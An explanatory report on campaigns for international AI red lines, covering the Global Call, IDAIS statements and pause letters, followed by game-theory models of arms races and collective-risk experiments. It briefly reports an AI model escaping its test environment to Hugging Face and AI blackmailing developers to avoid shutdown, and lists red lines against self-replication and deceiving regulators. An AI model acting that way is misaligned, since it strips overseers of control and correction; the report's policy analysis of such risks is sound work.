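# Will Governments and Companies Heed Calls for Binding International Limits on AI?

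## What the calls for AI red lines ask, and why many doubt them

An AI red line is a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that should hold under all circumstances. Examples would be bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without human permission. Since 2023, scientists, former heads of state and staff of AI companies have signed a series of public appeals for limits on AI. Most of these appeals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published on 22 September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. About five weeks before that deadline, the UN Secretary-General was still asking for safeguards and allowing another year for them, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI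 safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Many observers had never expected governments to reach an agreement in time.

### Uses and behaviours

A limit on use prohibits anyone who deploys or operates an AI system from using it for a forbidden purpose, even though the system is capable of it. A limit on behaviour instead requires the developer to build the system so that it never does the forbidden thing, whatever a user orders.

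*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, shows how a ban on impersonation can limit either how people use AI or how AI behaves. As a limit on use, nobody may direct an AI to mimic someone's voice or face. As a limit on behaviour, the system must never pass itself off as a human being, even in response to "jailbreaks", prompts that people write to get around a model's safety filters. The essay calls for every line to be precise enough to test. This would involve marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then working through cases until little grey area is left. That is easier for self-replication, since copying is an identifiable event, than for "power-seeking", since a system that acquires extra computing power to finish a harmless task has, in some sense, increased its power.

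The same writers put the burden of proof on developers. They doubt that the makers of today's language models could show that their systems will stay within a line ("probably they cannot"). They would still impose the requirement, as nuclear regulators do for power plants, and make developers who fail it redesign their systems. Taken literally, a behavioural red line of this kind could keep existing models off the market.

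Limits on uses alone would not cover harm that a system does without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, confirmed that one of its models had broken out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid shutdown "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

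### Four places to write a limit down

The rule "no AI system may copy itself without human approval" would have very different force in a treaty, a political declaration, a national law or a company's own policy.

A red line in a treaty would be a binding limit, one that states have a legal duty to keep. A state normally takes on that duty only once it has ratified the treaty, not just signed it, and the treaty has entered into force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It contains general duties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it is deliberately written to be neutral about particular technologies, so it is quite different from a list of red lines.

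A political declaration is a public statement of intent by governments or companies that creates no legal duty. In one such declaration, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU promised to identify thresholds for severe risk. A threshold is a measurable point, such as an amount of computing power or a tested capability, at which a limit applies. In the most recent declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit that helped to start the Global Call, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

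Laws are enforceable, but only within their jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and subliminal manipulation by AI, and regulators can punish a company that ignores the ban inside the EU. A company's own policy applies wherever the company operates, and it can be strict on paper. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the firm to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also set the threshold, runs the tests and can revise the document.

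### The Global Call

CeSIA, The Future Society (an AI governance nonprofit) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched the Call as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed by then, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). By mid-2026 the list had grown to over 300 people and 90 organisations.

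The list is unusual. It includes Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. Ahmet Üzümcü, also on the list, used to run the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton is Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese names include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and, among the organisations, the AI developer Z.ai. However, all the heads of state on the list have left office.

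The signers warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, and that meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years. They urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They say the lines should build on existing international frameworks and on what companies have already promised, so that every provider of advanced AI is held to the same thresholds.

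The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website gives ten examples of possible red lines, but the organisers do not endorse any specific ones. Some of the examples are listed with an earlier agreement that has a similar aim.

| Sample red line | Limit on | Earlier agreement the organisers cite |
|---|---|---|
| No handing of nuclear launch decisions to AI | use | US and Chinese heads of state, 2024 |
| No weapons that kill without meaningful human control | use | none |
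| No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | use | UNESCO recommendation, 193 states, 2021 |
| No AI that deceives users into thinking it is human | use | none |
| No AI-made child sexual abuse material or hidden manipulation of minors | use | none |
| No mass manipulation by AI more persuasive than human experts | use | none |
| No uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | behaviour | none |
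| No AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction | behaviour | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
| No AI that replicates or significantly improves itself without human authorisation | behaviour | statement by Chinese and Western scientists, 2024 |
| No AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it | behaviour | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 |

Only the red lines on nuclear launch and surveillance draw on agreements between governments specifically about AI, and neither agreement is a treaty. Only scientists and civil society support the lines on self-replication and shutdown, which are the two most closely related to the fear of losing control.

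The organisers say they left the choice open because the definitions have to come out of talks between scientists and diplomats. This is presumably also tactical, since people who disagree about the list can still sign, and governments keep the right to decide where the lines go. But it also means that a signature commits nobody to any particular prohibition. In workshops during the first six months, the organisers found some convergence, with the same six areas coming up repeatedly: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

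The organisers also left out the word "extinction", after some hesitation. They explained at the time that most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted would not have signed a text containing it. They settled on the loss of "meaningful human control" because it comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and because early readers found it more concrete. Some sympathisers were disappointed. Others asked why the sample red lines did not mention superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The organisers replied that the line on self-improvement should cover the systems that would lead to it.

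The organisers are more definite about the form of a treaty. They want three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms", and an independent body that the parties set up to oversee the treaty. Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. National governments would license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations, while an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would check compliance across borders.

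The Call's deadline is ambiguous. Read plainly, the text requires working, enforceable red lines by 31 December 2026. But the organisers' list of next steps ends with a much more modest target for that date, either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that opens negotiations on a treaty. Either would be a political declaration, and the organisers' timetable did not include a finished treaty by then. Anyone judging at the end of 2026 whether the Call succeeded will have to choose which target to use.

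### Three and a half years of appeals

Earlier campaigners appealed to companies first. In March 2023, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The letter collected 31,810 signatures. Three years later, the institute wrote in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that the letter "was not heeded".

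On 30 May 2023 the heads of two of those labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced. The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but made no request of anyone in particular. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

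Chinese and Western scientists have meanwhile met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and they did name specific lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which participants agreed in Beijing, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
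- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The Beijing participants asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and asked developers to show that the red lines would not be crossed. Six months later, in a Venice statement that appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists said domestic authorities should judge whether developers had shown this. Their newest appeal, from London, is narrower and calls on states to coordinate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

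On 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call, Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton backed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The ban would last until the work had "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement does not specify who would impose the ban, though it seems only governments could. It has about 134,000 signatures, several times as many as the pause letter. More than 60 civil society groups and experts have since called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI as a whole, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

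In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and others urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement until there is a safe way to do it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The signers write that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that outsiders verify, give an independent authority the power to enforce it, and open negotiations at once.

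### The doubt

Two days after the Global Call came out, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) said the series of calls felt like "experts screaming into the void". It said the US and China, home of the most powerful models, seemed unlikely to slow down for red lines, and predicted that more pleas would follow and "remain unaddressed". That forecast was based on a record of two and a half years, which is short by the standards of treaty-making.

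Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocks the signers for agreeing that something should be off limits but leaving governments to work out what, "and that's kinda the hard part". It also questions whether the US would take part. The US commitment to keep AI away from nuclear launch dated from the Biden administration, and some Trump intelligence officials were reportedly annoyed that AI companies would not let their tools be used for domestic surveillance. An analyst at Chatham House, a London policy institute, expected the UN's new AI bodies to be "mostly powerless", according to PBS's *Watch live day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025).

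Some doubt that governments will adopt a limit, others that the states that matter will join it, and others that the states that join will keep it. Even if one of these doubts proves wrong, the others may still be right. Most countries have banned anti-personnel landmines by treaty, but the largest military powers stayed out. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and kept making such weapons in secret.

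Whether governments adopt red lines depends largely on how much they are asked to accept. A willing majority at the UN could easily pass a resolution welcoming the idea, but enforceable prohibitions would be harder to adopt. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026. But that same month, Türk asked the Human Rights Council, "where is the action?"

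Which states matter depends on the red line. For self-replication or self-improvement, they are the few that host frontier developers or supply their chips, and an agreement without the US and China would leave out most of the strongest models. US President Donald Trump sided with the doubters in September 2026, telling the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But any state with cameras and a budget can break a ban on AI-driven mass surveillance, so a ban that binds only the AI superpowers would miss most of the possible offenders.

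Keeping a limit is the hardest of the three to judge in advance, partly because a state or company may act as it promised for reasons unrelated to the promise. The organisers of the Global Call argue that red lines are feasible because they are the lowest common denominator, the things no government wants to see happen. That helps with adoption, but the easiest lines to agree on may also be those that change least. A state that never meant to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons can comply with a ban on doing so without changing its plans, and its compliance is poor evidence that it would give up a capability it wants.

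## Theory: why rivals refuse limits, and when limits hold

Two powers can both prefer a world with a limit on AI and still both refuse to keep one. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple explanation. It also gives conditions under which rivals would keep a limit, though these are hard to meet.

### A race in numbers

In this example, two powers each choose whether to race towards more capable AI or hold back. The payoffs are illustrative. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, since they spend heavily and neither gains on the other. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

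Suppose that when one side holds back, the other gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. When one side races, the other gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Scott Barrett (1999), an economist who studies treaties, found at least aspects of it in the overfishing of tuna, the pollution of the Black Sea and climate change. A signed promise to hold back would not, by itself, change the payoffs.

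Signatories of the appeals for AI limits would object that these payoffs leave out the danger. Let c be the loss that each power expects, from an accident or losing control of AI, if either one races. A power that held back suffers this loss too.

| Own choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 − c |
| Race | 4 − c | 1 − c |

Once c exceeds 1, a side does best to hold back if its rival holds back, because 3 is more than 4 − c. But it still does best to race if its rival races, because 1 − c is more than 0 − c however large c becomes. The game is now an assurance game, so the greater danger has made mutual restraint possible without ruling out a race.

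Racing always brings a power an extra 1, while holding back avoids the loss c only if its rival holds back too. If the power puts the chance of the rival holding back at p, it should hold back when p times c is more than 1. If c is 2, it needs to think the rival's restraint more likely than not. If c is 1.25, it needs to be more than 80% sure. Some companies already make their restraint conditional on their rivals' restraint. Anthropic's latest safety policy commits it to matching a competitor's risk-reduction posture for highly capable models, according to Charbel-Raphaël, a campaigner for AI red lines.

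Now suppose that c is only 0.5, so that fear alone is not enough, but the powers have signed a limit. Let d be the chance that a cheat is detected, and F the penalty if it is. Each power keeps its word, as long as the other does, if

3 > 4 − c − dF

With c = 0.5 and F = 2, the chance of detection must exceed 0.25, which is not a very high standard. But this assumes that every detected breach brings the full penalty. If the other side leaves half of these breaches unpunished, the average penalty falls to 1 and the chance of detection must exceed 0.5. NIPP (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better detection will achieve less than its supporters hope.

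The two sides may also disagree about c. Suppose one power's leaders believe it is 2 and the other's believe it is 0.2. Without a penalty, the unworried power races whatever the other does. The worried power would hold back only if its rival did, so it races too. Even two worried powers will race if each believes the other is unworried. The 2023 statement on extinction risk was meant to address this problem by making experts' concern common knowledge, but experts do not decide whether to race.

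A power's professed alarm about AI is weak evidence that it will hold back. A power that intends to race gains 3 if its rival holds back, so it has reason to profess alarm whether or not it feels any. A treaty can make up for disagreement about the danger, but it has to be strict enough to deter the less worried party. With c = 0.2 and F = 2, the chance of detecting that party's cheating must exceed 0.4.

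### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from a similar puzzle. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, yet rational states fight. He argued that this happens partly because states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, and partly because of the commitment problem. A state may be unable to credibly promise to keep a bargain, even one that both sides would prefer to war.

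Bargains over sources of power are especially vulnerable. According to Wikisum's summary of Fearon, a state that gains resources through a bargain cannot credibly promise to use them only for peaceful purposes. Frontier AI could be an extreme case. If the leading power offered to share the benefits of advanced AI in return for its rival stopping development, the rival would fall behind and then have little means of holding the leader to the offer. The worked game fixed F at 2, but a state that cheats successfully may become too strong for anyone to punish.

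A rival that foresees this may prefer to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of the commitment problem. The argument depends on a large lead being possible and on rivals seeing it coming. If several powers stay close in AI capability, they have much less reason to strike first.

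Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war and that the underlying problem is again commitment. Superintelligence may seem like an indivisible prize, because only one power can be first to it. But two powers could run a joint project, or share the proceeds of one, if each could trust the other to honour the arrangement afterwards.

### Agreements without an enforcer

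An outside authority could solve the worked game by punishing any side that raced. An expected penalty above 1 would make holding back each side's best choice, whatever its rival did. No authority has that kind of power over the US and China. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, took the absence of an enforcer as the defining feature of international environmental treaties. They have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps the agreement out of self-interest.

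Rivals can sometimes penalize cheating themselves. Suppose the two powers face the original choice every year, and each goes back to racing for good once it catches the other cheating. A cheat gains an extra 1 in the year before its rival finds out, then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year. That should deter a patient government, but much less so if the race will be short and the winner's lead permanent, because few later years would remain in which to lose anything. People who expect AI to speed up its own development therefore have particular reason to doubt that the threat of renewed racing would be enough.

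Limits are harder to sustain with more parties. Barrett (1994) found in two different models that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing agreements achieve little beyond what the countries would do anyway. A simplified example shows why there is a trade-off between wide membership and strict limits. In a group of ten states, suppose each state that keeps a limit loses 5.5 but brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. An agreement needs at least six members for them to gain, since each then receives 6 and loses 5.5. If one of the six left, the remaining five would receive less than they lost and would abandon the limit, so the state that left would lose its gain too. But if there were seven members, any one of them could leave and still benefit from the others' restraint, so membership settles at six.

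If the benefit rises from 1 to 3, two members are enough to make an agreement worthwhile. By the same reasoning, no larger group is stable, so the other eight states stay out. Fewer states therefore join when the agreement could gain them more. Side payments, or links to other matters such as trade, can weaken this effect.

An AI agreement would need fewer states than a climate treaty, since only a few host frontier developers. But staying out could also be more attractive, because a country that ignores an AI treaty might overtake its members, while one that ignores a climate treaty gets the same climate as everyone else. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, and warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate but linked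 agreements on individual gases. The equivalent for AI would be a treaty for each red line, so that a dispute over self-improvement need not delay a rule on nuclear launch.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason, because a state can prove it is keeping a deal by letting inspectors see enough to confirm it.

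In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If the attempt hasn't yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The state that could arm will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the deal saves the two sides by preventing an arms race or a war. G is how much better off a state is when newly armed than when facing punishment, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. This fuller version of the condition in the worked game replaces d with τ, and F with the loss of the deal's benefits. A state is harder to hold to a deal if it can arm quickly (a high λ) or if its weapons resemble civilian goods (a low τ).

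Inspections raise τ, but an inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it. So there is a minimum level of openness, below which the watching state can't be sure its rival is complying, and a maximum, above which it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without it, in their model, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could agree to perfect monitoring. The watching state would then know at once if its rival was arming, and could respond as well as it could have without a deal.

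Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the offices of the security service that protected Saddam. It had good reason to be afraid, because the US was trying to overthrow it and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the US went to war.

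A better inspection procedure can sometimes remove the obstacle. In the early 1980s the US proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept it either. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987, after negotiators settled on intrusive inspections with access to only one production facility, where a sensor could detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Between the world wars, the great powers managed without inspectors by limiting large warships, which took years to build and were almost impossible to hide, but they failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies.

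The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off is clearly important. But Coe and Vaynman chose the three settings they studied, so it is hard to say how often other obstacles alone would have prevented a deal. They expect the trade-off to be milder where both sides trust a neutral inspector, where satellites or other sensors can monitor from outside, and where societies are open. An agreement between the US and China would lack some of these advantages. American officials in the Cold War believed their country's openness put it at a disadvantage against a closed rival, and officials today might well think the same.

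### Dual-use technology

AI also has both civilian and military uses. This alone doesn't rule out arms control, since every modern arms control agreement covers something with a civilian use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two properties of a technology matter: distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike, and a close look will expose many other secrets if the technology is widely used.

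The study covered 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. States have limited long-range missiles since the 1970s, when the missiles were easy to tell apart from space rockets and had few other uses. Nuclear plants for power and for bombs look much the same, but they are isolated from the rest of the economy, so governments could tolerate close inspection. Warships and civilian ships are both common but look different, so rivals could check limits from a distance.

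Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" of technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. It includes cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The only agreement they found there was the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. Space technology is the most informative example because it moved into the dead zone. The US accepted the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections because its intelligence agencies could tell one sort of satellite from another. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, the Americans had no good way to prove that it didn't belong there, and three rounds of talks failed.

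Vaynman and Volpe expect the obstacles to limits on military AI to be insurmountable, because an observer might need access to a system's inner workings to tell what it is for, and that access could expose other weapons and commercial products. However, AI was not one of their 24 cases, and their conclusion about military applications applies less well to a limit on a step in making AI that is large, slow and physical. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production needs a few big plants while weaponisation can go on unnoticed at many military bases. Training a model in huge data centres may be more like producing nuclear material than turning it into weapons, depending on whether outsiders can check what the computers are doing.

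For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating the behaviour of states rather than capabilities. For AI, this would favour limits on use over limits on what systems can do. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which may be tolerable for an AI-run propaganda campaign but is much less so for a system that has escaped human control.

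### Lines that hold and lines that slip

States that want a limit still have to decide where to set it. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can coordinate without talking if one option stands out, and called such options focal points. Two people who lose each other in a city will probably go to an obvious landmark. In war, both armies can recognise a rule against any use of poison gas, but if the rule allowed some gas, they would argue over how much was too much.

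Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that when states draw lines to deter each other, challengers look for ways to gain ground without clearly crossing them. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 were aimed at a grey area, such as an island between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. In his theory, a line invites such moves if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

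Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons offer examples of each. A ceiling on uranium enrichment is arbitrary if nothing important changes just above it, so a small breach looks too trivial to punish. A US envoy's warning that Iran must not get "too close for comfort" to a bomb, described in Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?*, was imprecise. A ban on extracting plutonium is incomplete because a country can make a bomb from enriched uranium instead. A ban on assembling a weapon is nearly unverifiable because the work is small in scale and can pass for ordinary explosives testing.

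Two sample red lines from the Global Call do rather differently on this test.

| Fault | No handing of nuclear launch decisions to AI | No AI that replicates or significantly improves itself without human authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | No. "A human decides" is a natural stopping point. | Partly. Unauthorised copying stands out, but "significantly" has no natural boundary. |
| Imprecise | Partly. An officer might approve an AI's recommendation with no time to question it. | Yes. "Itself" may or may not include a successor model, and one signature could cover months of automated research. |
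| Incomplete | Partly. AI could still interpret the warnings of an attack on which the humans rely. | Yes. One AI system could improve a different one. |
| Unverifiable | Largely. The software is inside some of the most secret military systems. | Largely. Self-improvement can look like ordinary AI research. |

Neither line passes, but the nuclear one seems more likely to hold. Governments would probably gain little by cheating on it, so even poor detection might be enough. Automated AI research could be worth a great deal to whoever has it, so a line against it would need much better detection and a heavier penalty.

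Splitting the second line into separate limits on copying and self-improvement would help. A ban on unauthorised copying is fairly clear by itself. For self-improvement, negotiators could replace "significantly" with a numerical threshold, such as a maximum amount of compute for unsupervised AI research. That would make the line more precise but also more arbitrary. A developer slightly over the maximum could reasonably say that nothing dangerous happens at that exact point, and experiments suggest that cooperation suffers when nobody knows where the danger begins.

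Altman's lines are threats by one state against another, whereas AI red lines would also apply to the states that drew them. Those states would still have to respond when one of them crossed a line. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, thinks red lines are valuable only if they have force behind them. He compares the current ones to a sign in a shrinking reservoir that forbids drinking below a certain level, which the managers keep moving down. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers 2022) also warns that an adversary can ignore a red line, though it doesn't recommend giving up on red lines.

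### The unknown payoffs

All of this depends on payoffs that nobody knows and that game theory can't determine. Someone who expects the winner of the race to dominate the world might raise the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 40. Without penalties, a power would then hold back alongside its rival only if c exceeded 37. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own AI would set c so high that winning would bring no gain.

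The example also simplifies by treating each "power" as a single actor, when each consists of a government, an army and several companies with different interests. A company that wins the race keeps much of the profit, while other people bear most of the loss from a disaster. The company may therefore want to race even when its country would be better off holding back.

Governments may also have reasons for signing beyond those in the example. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that policymakers have sought advantage through arms control as well as stability and disarmament, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three in its 1972 treaty on missile defences. A government might accept an AI limit because it expects the limit to hurt its rival more. Uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible, Vaynman argues in a recent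 book, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

Even knowing each side's exact payoffs would not always be enough to predict the outcome. In an assurance game, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

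## Experiments on shared danger and treaty design

Researchers cannot predict from theory alone what rivals will expect of each other, so they have had people play games of shared danger for real money and asked large samples of the public which treaties they would support. The games below simulate climate change or an unnamed danger. None of them involves AI, but two of the surveys do.

### The collective-risk game

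In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, then saw what the others had paid. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of that money. The researchers set the risk at 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest, and told the students which applied.

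A student who paid a fair share of the target, €20, had €20 left if the group succeeded. A student could instead pay nothing and hope to keep the full €40.

| Risk of losing everything if the group fell short | Average left to a student who paid nothing in a failed group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% risk are unsurprising, since students did better on average by keeping their money. At 90%, half the groups still failed, even though success was worth five times as much as failure and everyone could work that out.

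A limit that demands little could make sense even to people who think an AI disaster is unlikely. Players in the game together had to contribute half their money, but at a 10% risk, a fair share of up to €4 would have been worth paying. The bottom row therefore may not show how a government that puts the risk of an AI disaster at 10% would respond to a less demanding limit.

Unlike diplomats, the students could not discuss a plan. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) describes a later experiment of the same kind, in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects. The messages helped cooperative players keep cooperating after a poor start but had no effect on committed free riders.

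### When nobody knows where the danger begins

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett, the treaty economist, and Astrid Dannenberg put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

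Half of the groups knew that the danger began below 150 chips. The others knew only that the danger point was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. Within each half, some groups knew the loss would be €15 and others knew only that it would be between €10 and €20.

When students knew the danger point, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one person bought far fewer chips than promised. When students did not know the danger point, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun. The uninformed groups had proposed buying about 166 chips on average, compared with 150 in the informed groups, but they bought fewer than 80.

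The difference arises because uncertainty about the danger point changes how much an additional expensive chip is worth to its buyer. If the danger point is known to be 150 and the group has 149 chips, the next chip costs €1 and saves the buyer €15. If the danger point could be anywhere between 100 and 200, a chip bought within that range cuts the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Each chip also pays every member €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. The ten members together get back €2, so they would all gain if everyone bought, but each does better by leaving it to the others, which turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

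If the range of uncertainty is w chips wide, an extra chip within it is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covers the €1 price only if w is no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges both narrower and wider than this.

| Danger point | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
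|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and are presumably the same groups, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of being safe. Widening the range to 140 to 160, less than 7% either side of the middle, was enough to stop every group from guaranteeing its safety.

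Nobody knows to within 7% how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it. An exact compute threshold in a treaty would set a legal limit without showing where that point is. In the games with a known danger point, crossing it automatically brought a loss. For an AI red line to deter the parties in the same way, they would have to believe that crossing it would bring a penalty.

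Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for the climate. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. But *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) found in the laboratory that linking a shared problem to trade could help or hurt. Groups did better when they had more to gain from trade relative to the shared problem, and when they made decisions together instead of one by one.

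Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the 2012 experiment, but that does not show that disagreement about how bad an AI disaster could be is harmless. Every student was told the same range of possible losses, and even the smallest, €10, justified paying €6 for a fair share of 15 chips. Some people in the AI debate think the expected loss is close to zero. For them, the better comparison is Milinski's groups with a 10% risk, none of which reached the target.

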